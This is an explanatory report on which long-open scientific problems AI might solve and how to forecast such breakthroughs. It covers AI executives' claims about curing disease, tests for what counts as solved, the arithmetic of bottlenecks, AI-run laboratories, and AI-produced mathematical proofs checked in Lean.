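# Which long-standing scientific problems AI might solve, and how to forecast such breakthroughs

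## The claims, and what would count as solving each problem

Some scientific problems have stayed open for decades or centuries despite sustained work. They include settling famous unproved statements in mathematics, joining gravity and quantum mechanics in one theory, generating electricity from nuclear fusion, and preventing or curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and ageing. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to contribute to such problems. The best-known early case is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists had pursued that goal for about 50 years, and AlphaFold won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Progress since then has been very uneven. In 2026 AI proved or disproved several of the most famous open statements in mathematics, but no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached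 the market by August of that year.

Forecasting a breakthrough means assigning it a probability and a date. This requires knowing exactly what is predicted and what would show that it had come true. Public discussion of AI and science is often vague about both.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

Transformer, a publication about AI, wrote in August 2026 that curing cancer, if not all disease, had for some time been "a nearly universal feature" of AI chief executives' public statements. The statements sound alike but differ a good deal in their firmness and assumptions.

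In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with the help of AI, as VentureBeat reported. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* says he believed the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Given the "maybe" and the "could", this is better read as a hope than as a prediction. He also put artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human-level abilities) five to ten years away, so his timeline for ending disease overlaps heavily with his timeline for building AGI.

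He was more specific about drugs. He told the programme that designing one takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI could "maybe" cut the years to months or even weeks. That claim covers only design, which is one part of developing a medicine. In a later interview, Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he said that drugs would still have to go through human trials. He also described solving all disease as an ambitious goal that has to be broken into intermediate steps. The interviewer noticed that he prefers the word "solve" to "cure".

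Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made broader claims, mostly without dates. In a September 2024 post that Fortune (2024) quoted, he listed "the discovery of all of physics" among the triumphs that "will eventually become commonplace". This is a prediction, but without a deadline it could never be shown to be wrong. Altman (2025) came closer to giving a date in a June 2025 blog post. He wondered what people will have discovered by 2035, and wrote that "maybe we will go from solving high-energy physics one year" to starting to colonise space the next. (High-energy physics is the study of the basic particles and forces.) In a February 2025 post, he only asked readers to "imagine a world where we cure all diseases".

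Altman's best-known sentence on cancer dates from September 2025: "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The claim is only about working out how to cure cancer, which is a smaller achievement than curing it, and it assumes that AI stays on the path OpenAI expects. Altman was using cancer as an example to argue for building more data centres, and he gave a personal tutor for every student on earth as another use for the same computers.

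According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so. Quantum gravity is the missing theory that would join gravity to quantum mechanics. Deutsch agreed that this would be a real test of AGI. Neither man was predicting that GPT-8 would pass it.

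The most detailed claim, and the one with the most conditions, comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, expects AI to deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". The clock for those five to ten years starts only when what he calls powerful AI exists. By this he means a system that

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields;
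- can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and ordering materials;
- works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time;
- runs in millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he then set the question of timing aside.

Amodei's argument for the speed-up starts from his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Researchers had known of its natural form in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. From cases like this he concludes that a lack of talent holds such discoveries back, and that powerful AI could make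 them at least ten times as frequent. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because of several limits, including that some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes time.

Amodei is more guarded about particular diseases than his headline figure suggests. He writes that reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases "seem possible", though some rare and difficult types may persist. He expects Alzheimer's disease to become preventable, but damage already done "may be very difficult to reverse". Human lifespan might double to 150 years. Amodei calls all of this guesswork and says he used no rigorous method to compile the list. He wrote in October 2024 that the whole list might be complete in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036, if everything went right on an aggressive timetable.

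In a post from 15 August 2026 (Ma, 2026), which Willison (2026) reproduces at length, Amodei conceded that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché, that most people find it deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He also described "early glimmers" in biology and medicine, and said he would make no empty promises before there were real accomplishments to show.

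The large claims soon returned. In September, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported Amodei's prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. On 10 November, Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors with a video in which Amodei says of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

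This is a prediction, softened only by "I think". Its deadline, late 2036, matches the end of the 2024 essay's aggressive timetable, but it omits the essay's condition that powerful AI arrive and its exceptions for rare cancers and for people who already have Alzheimer's. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders write more carefully of "potentially curing" such diseases. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year date impossible, and Constantin reports that doctors also objected.

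### What "solved" means in each field

In this report, a problem counts as solved only when it meets a stated test that outsiders can check. The phrase "relics of the past" is too vague to be such a test. If deaths from cancer had fallen by two thirds by 2036, Amodei's supporters could fairly call that a triumph, his critics could point out that people still die of cancer, and the phrase would not settle who was right. The right kind of test depends on the field.

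Mathematics is the easiest field in which to judge a solution, because a proof is either right or wrong and checking it takes no experiment. Specialists can read the proof, and if the author has written it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer can check every step. People must still confirm that the statement in the Lean file is the one mathematicians were asking about, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not solve the problem. In physics, a theory of quantum gravity would also need experimental support, because it could be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the universe.

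A fusion plant has to deliver net power, and whether it does depends on which energy inputs are counted. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to do it. Physicists were right to celebrate getting more energy out than the laser light put in, but an electricity company would care about how the output compares with the energy drawn from the grid.

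Cancer is over 200 diseases with different causes and treatments, so a cure for one may not work on another. Progress against cancer as a whole can still be measured by the death rate, adjusted for age because an ageing population would otherwise push it up even while treatment improved. Survival after diagnosis is a poorer measure, because finding a tumour two years earlier adds two years to measured survival even if the patient dies on the same day.

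The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of measure. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and infers that medicine is on track to eliminate most cancer this century without AI. At a steady 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, but a 95% fall would take about 148 years. That is well over half a century longer than it would take to eliminate "most cancer". To reach 95% within ten years, the death rate would have to fall by about 26% every year.

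A forecaster must first say whether solving Alzheimer's disease means preventing, stopping or reversing it, and then choose what to measure. A drug may clear a suspect protein from the brain, which a scan can show fairly soon, without improving the patient's memory. The scan result is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. A test for "solved" should use the outcome itself.

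Ageing is the hardest of these problems to define because scientists have not agreed on how to measure it. They could use years of life, years of good health (healthspan), or changes in the blood and cells that tend to come with age. Amodei guesses that reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing missing. He adds that they must be hard to game, since a treatment might improve the marker and leave the person ageing as before. His figure of 150 years can't be tested soon, because the longest verified human life is 122 years and nobody alive can reach 150 for at least another 25 years. A trial can give an answer sooner by measuring death rates. Adult death rates double with roughly every eight years of age, so a treatment that halved them would make people about eight years younger in that respect.

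| Problem | Test for "solved" | Where outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A complete proof or disproof of the original statement that passes a check in Lean or wins general acceptance among specialists | The Lean file or the published proof |
| Fusion | Over 30 consecutive days, a plant sends more electricity to the grid than its whole site draws | Meter readings |
| Cancer | The age-adjusted US death rate from all cancers stands at least 95% below its 2024 level | National death statistics |
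| Alzheimer's disease | In a Phase III trial (the large final test of benefit), a treatment cuts new cases of Alzheimer's dementia by at least 80% in people at risk, and a major regulator approves it | The trial report and the approval |
| Ageing | In a Phase III trial in healthy older people, a treatment at least halves the yearly rate of deaths and first major age-related diseases, taken together | The trial report |

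Another forecaster could reasonably choose different thresholds, and these five are not equally demanding. The cancer test requires treatments to reach nearly everyone in a large country, while the Alzheimer's and ageing tests each require only one very successful treatment. A treatment could pass the ageing test without coming close to doubling the human lifespan. For all five, people who disagree about AI could look up whether the threshold has been met.

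### How a probabilistic forecast works

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, such as "a 20% chance that the fusion test is met by the end of 2035". One outcome rarely shows whether such a forecast was right, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. Forecasts are easier to judge over a long record, where about twenty of every hundred events forecast at 20% should have occurred.

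Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The table gives the core of these rules, and a real forecasting question would add a deadline, a named data source and rules for ambiguous cases. For cancer, the criteria would have to specify which year's death statistics count, since these are published with a delay, and how to resolve the question if officials change how they classify causes of death.

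To choose the number, forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Hassabis told Fortune that only about 10% of drugs succeed, and that Isomorphic, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, had about 17 programmes under way. If each had a 10% chance and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one approved drug would be 1 − 0.9^17, or about 83%. This starting estimate is probably too high, because the usual 10% figure counts drugs from their first test in people, a stage Isomorphic had not reached, and programmes that share a method may well fail together.

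A base rate is calculated from a set of past cases, called its reference class, and much disagreement about AI is about which class to use. A forecaster could compare Isomorphic's drugs with all drugs, with cancer drugs, or with earlier drugs designed by computer, and get a different base rate each time. The choice matters a lot for the forecast of a 150-year lifespan. Amodei observes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, and treats a second doubling as a continuation of that trend. But the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and he accepts that slowing ageing would take different methods, so it is debatable whether the twentieth century belongs in the reference class.

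A claim about what will happen within a set time after powerful AI arrives is a conditional forecast, because its probability assumes that powerful AI does arrive. Converting it into an ordinary forecast means multiplying that probability by the chance that powerful AI arrives, then adding the chance that it doesn't and the result happens anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that powerful AI arrives by the end of 2028, a 30% chance that the cancer test is met by 2038 if it does, and a 1% chance if it does not. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 18%. Someone who thinks powerful AI would probably not end cancer within ten years might give the same 18% as someone who thinks it surely would but is unlikely to arrive in time.

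## What makes a scientific problem open to AI

Extra intelligence helps much more with some scientific problems than with others, so how much powerful AI could achieve in ten years depends on the problem. A mathematician can finish a proof with a good enough idea, but a biologist who has an idea for slowing ageing still has to test it, and extra intelligence doesn't shorten the time mice take to grow old.

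### Five properties that help

AI does best when the goal specifies what a program should produce, such as the shape of a given protein. "Cure cancer" is less clear because it leaves open whether the product should be a pill, a vaccine or an engineered cell. A quick and reliable way to check answers, such as computer-checked proof in mathematics, also helps because an AI can then make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that pass. Without such a check, more attempts mostly produce more plausible wrong answers for people to sort through.

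The third property is plentiful data, or a simulator accurate enough to use in place of the real system. Biologists have no equations for the body comparable to those meteorologists use to describe the atmosphere. McCarty (2024) writes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, that when a scientist moves a plant gene into the bacterium *E. coli*, nobody really knows whether the cell will make a working protein until someone tries it.

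Where data and simulators fall short, researchers must run experiments, and progress depends heavily on how long each one takes. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and human cells about once a day, while Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Progress also depends on how many experiments must be done in sequence. A well-funded laboratory can run a thousand independent one-week experiments in a week, but a chain of 50, each designed from the result of the one before, takes nearly a year.

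A problem does not need all five properties. Proving a theorem takes no experiments, and fast, cheap experiments can make up for poor data.

### AlphaFold as the model case

A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what it can stick to. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take years. AlphaFold had to produce a set of three-dimensional coordinates, so what counted as an answer was clear.

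AlphaFold had unusually good training data. Structural biologists had been depositing their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and it held about 170,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold. Each entry paired a protein's sequence with its measured shape, so DeepMind could train on the results of slow experiments that had already been done.

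The field also had a trusted test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can do well by memorising published answers. Independent assessors compare the teams' predictions with the measured structures. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly reflects how much of the chain lies close to its true position. A score of about 90 is regarded as comparable to an experiment. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4.

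In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly every human protein. The Transformer article quotes a structural biologist as saying, "I think everything I've been working on is just … done."

Cures did not follow, because a protein's shape is only a small part of what a drug developer needs to know. Some illnesses, such as sickle cell anaemia, are caused by one faulty molecule, but most cancers and Alzheimer's disease are not. Transformer points out that a breast tumour releases proteins into the bloodstream that prepare other organs to receive tumour cells before any have spread. Knowing the shape of all those proteins would not explain why they have this effect or how to stop it. There is also no "Cancer Data Bank" that pairs each patient's disease with the treatment that would have cured it.

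### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

Economists use "marginal returns" for the amount that one more unit of something, such as labour, adds to output. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same thing about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a task, and how soon? His guess at what limits the answer has five parts:

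- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some fields lack data, particle physics among them, and more intelligence does not make up for it.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex or chaotic, so that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Humans impose constraints, through laws, clinical trial requirements and reluctance to change their habits.
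- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects all but the last of these to loosen with time. AI might, for example, find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Noahpinion, conjectures a more radical limit, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns and improving it is like "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Amodei's argument depends only on the weaker assumption that biology is still short of talent.

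He gives three reasons for believing this, and so for expecting at least ten times as many major biological discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries, such as CRISPR, could have been made years earlier. And successful projects are often scrappy ones that few people believed in, so ingenuity seems to matter more than money. He adds that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them at once.

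These are reasonable grounds for expecting some acceleration, but they are drawn from past successes, which don't show how many equally clever ideas failed in the laboratory. The CRISPR example is also weaker than it looks. Biologists first noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987 but did not show that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. A more talented field might well have been quicker, but some of the delay came from the need for experiments rather than from waiting for someone to have the idea.

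### Missing measurements

Several scientists whom Transformer interviewed or quoted think the most important shortage is of observations. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, thinks biomedicine is limited by "our ability to go out and gather the most useful observations" as well as by cleverness. Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of Gordian Biotechnology, expects AI to hit a bottleneck wherever a question needs data that nobody can generate at scale. Kimmel gives the example of a primate's lifespan, which no laboratory can practically measure thousands of times.

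Existing data may not fill the gap. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe wrote that his field has a lot of data but does not know how to clean and categorise them, or even whether anyone can. Published results are also a biased sample, because scientists seldom report experiments that failed. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) gives this as one reason models that predict biological outcomes are not yet accurate enough. Some of the most useful facts are also hard to record. A biopsy shows a tumour at only one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so a researcher cannot watch that cell become resistant to a drug.

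Amodei answered a version of this objection in 2024. He imagined AI as a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, run them through robots or by instructing people, and invent new ways of measuring. He wrote that people are wrong to picture AI as a tool for analysing data that others supply.

This is a good answer to Lowe, since a laboratory can record new data properly from the start, including failures. It also partly answers the biopsy problem. McCarty describes Live-seq, in which scientists draw a tiny amount of fluid from a living cell and read the RNA in it without killing the cell. AI could plausibly invent more tools like this. It is a much weaker answer to Kimmel's primate problem. A virtual biologist could look for a blood marker that predicts lifespan, but someone would have to follow enough animals until they die to confirm that the marker works.

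### The arithmetic of a speed-up

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. Suppose AI can accelerate a share f of a project and makes that share s times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, the accelerated part now takes f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to scientific progress. Under this law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If 60% of a project's time is spent thinking and AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of its former time, so it goes about 2.5 times faster. Making the thinking a million times faster would hardly change this, because the other 40% would still take as long as it did.

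| Share of the work that AI accelerates | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

*Each figure is the number of times faster that the whole project goes.*

The top row follows an illustration from Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project. AI that thinks 100 times faster would have to take over about 91% of the work to make a project ten times faster.

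Amodei's tenfold claim is about the number of discoveries, though, while the formula is about how long one project takes. A field that runs ten times as many projects at once could make ten times as many discoveries without finishing any one project sooner.

The formula also leaves out the money AI saves. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models a research group that can reallocate its budget. If AI makes 60% of the spending unnecessary, the group can move that money to the other 40%, which then has 2.5 times its old funding. With bottlenecks as strong as Jones considers typical, this raises the maximum gain from 2.5-fold to 6.25-fold (2.5 × 2.5). A tenfold gain then requires AI to free about 68% of the budget instead of 90%. He estimates bottleneck strength from research on how human team members' contributions combine across hundreds of fields, so the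 estimate is only indirect evidence about AI.

How much the extra money helps depends on what work remains. It can buy more mice and incubators, but a study of aging still has to wait for the mice to grow old. Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all of the work is thinking. He thinks progress may accelerate only modestly in drug development, where experiments are a large share of the work.

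### Shrinking the remaining 40%

The 40% can change. Researchers need fewer experiments when they choose them well, and robots can work through the night. Some of the waits could also get shorter. Copying DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because biologists grow the DNA inside *E. coli*. McCarty suggests switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or finding a way to do without living cells.

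Evidence that AI is already speeding up research calls for some care. A widely shared paper by an MIT doctoral student claimed that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials than colleagues without it. *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* (Piper, 2026) describes the paper as a notorious fraud.

The best evidence on choosing experiments comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. They only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single AI chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best expert attempt on each problem to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 2.3 figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval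 from 1.15 to 4.37.

If AI brought the same saving to the experimental 40% of the project above, the whole project would go about 5.6 times faster instead of 2.5 times. That is doubtful, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which most of biology lacks. They also report that this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results, ignoring the computing time used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

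TasteVal does not test whether AI can pick a problem worth working on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer, because models must choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Its Claude Fable 5 model scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Laboratories run by AI

A self-driving laboratory connects automated equipment to software that uses the results so far to select the next experiment. Such laboratories existed before today's language models, which have made them more flexible. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command is more serious than a false sentence, because it can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger.

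OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins more cheaply, using a mixture of cell machinery instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method. Michael Jewett, a Stanford scientist who works on the same process, called it "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The same article also reports an error in which GPT-5 included so many ingredients in a recipe that the specified amount of water was negative.

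This problem suited AI in almost every way, with a single number to improve, results within a day, and thousands of tests that could run in parallel. OpenAI says it has shown the result for only one protein and that people still had to handle reagents and improve protocols.

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles longer and more varied procedures. The preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and *Nature* published the work in November 2026. According to Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), it coordinates more than 20 types of instrument. In one run it stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA and read the data back without error, taking 11,382 steps over about 203 hours. People mostly just cleared waste and topped up supplies. When several procedures ran at once,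 AutoDNA's scheduling cut the total time to about a third.

In a separate task, AutoDNA tuned a method of making DNA with enzymes and reached a yield of 97.8% per step, about what human experts had achieved. So far it has saved labour and waiting time more than it has improved the chemistry. James Zou of Stanford, commenting in *Nature*, noted that AI may design a promising molecule in minutes, but testing it still takes weeks or months.

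*Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that a Swedish and British team went further towards open-ended discovery. Their software used nearly 60,000 facts about yeast to generate 1,933 predictions about how amino acids affect its resistance to chemical stress. AI agents planned the tests and robots ran them. Some predictions held up, such as that arginine would make caffeine more harmful to yeast, but others failed. For example, lysine protected yeast from high sugar levels, although the software had predicted the opposite. Each test still took about 20 hours because the yeast needed that long to grow.

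Robots also miss things a person might notice. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its experiments. To catch the problem, a robot would have to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

Checking results can also become a bottleneck. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials around the clock, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. A faster laboratory produces more results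 to check, and the time people spend checking them is part of the 1 − f in the formula.

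## How AI has solved open problems in mathematics

Pure mathematics needs no experiments, and a computer can usually check a finished proof within hours or days, so the hard part is finding the proof. In 2026, AI companies showed that models could do much of this search on their own.

### From a request to a checked proof

A person usually starts the work by choosing a problem and typing a short request. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes one such run. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas of its own, and when none worked, Sumner told it to try again.

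This time Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model with their own tasks. Two of them developed the key mathematical ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas and found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The agents ran thousands of numerical tests, a quick way to discard wrong ideas before trying to prove them. They also downloaded 54 earlier papers to check whether anyone had already found their result, and then proved it again from scratch. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The agents proved a new result that was weaker than the hypothesis, but did not prove the hypothesis itself.

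At this stage the proof is still in ordinary mathematical prose, and copies of one model may all overlook the same mistake. The next step is to write the proof in Lean. A published proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a Lean proof can have no gaps, so the code can be far longer than the paper. Lean converts the code into a chain of elementary steps, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks each step against fixed logical rules.

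People then have to find out what the computer has checked. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians meant?
- Does the code compile, so that Lean gets through all of it without an error?
- Does the code prove that exact statement, or a lookalike with altered definitions?
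- Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

Software can answer most of the last three questions, although the second may require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores.

A person has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this at once. Checking is much harder when the statement depends on concepts that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, does not yet contain. One recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry,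 needed more than 10,000 lines of new code.

### What a Lean check guarantees

If the answers to all four questions are satisfactory, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or whether anyone has read it. Lean's kernel has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so careful checkers also use independently written kernels.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may be weaker than the result a company announces. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee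 wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's work passed them. On Xena, Buzzard counts 290 results in a large OpenAI release that came with Lean code, and says that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of those papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

A Lean check also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct, because the two may contain different proofs. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found this mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but readers can't rely on it to confirm the paper's explanation of why the theorem is true.

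### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity (internal friction) ν, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side contains the pressure, the friction and any outside force f, such as the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid keeps its volume. Engineers use these equations every day, but nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so, or whether there can be a "blowup", in which the speed at some point becomes infinite after a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each.

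On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents searched for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages. The search was equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives an estimate of at least $10 million including electricity, and says that the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute expertise in the subject. Both estimates exceed the $1 million prize, which OpenAI said it would not seek.

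The agents built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had worked on for years and few others were using. The pair constructed an infinite series of "layers", each a well-behaved solution with a smooth outside force, and combined them into a new solution that blows up. But the combined force could be rough even though each layer's force was smooth, much as an infinite sum of smooth waves can have a jagged graph. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and the agents found a cascade of layers that kept the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

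There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI borrowed from more recent work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI models to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI admits that rumours of their progress prompted its own attempt. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had then adopted the pair's method, and that Bubeck replied, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Even if Bubeck is right, hearing that somebody has nearly reached a goal is useful because it suggests that a proof is within reach. The 88 hours therefore probably understate how long a search would take on a problem without such rumours.

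Some critics also object that the solution itself exploits a loophole, because it uses a force designed to make the fluid blow up, according to the Taiwanese news report *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026). But the official description allows a smooth outside force, so OpenAI answered the question the institute asked. Whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force is arguably the more interesting question. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that it can, but they have not released the computer calculation it depends on.

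### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to nearly all complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has real part exactly 1/2, so these zeros all lie on one vertical line. The positions of the zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion (about 37.6 billion) is off by at most about 1.1 million.

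Mathematicians had shown over several decades that at least 41.6% of the zeros relevant to the Riemann hypothesis lie on the critical line. In Sumner's experiment in August, Claude raised that bound to 67.2% by combining recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. This result is not close to a proof. Even a bound of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because a negligible share of the infinitely many zeros could still lie off the line, and a single one would make the hypothesis false. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

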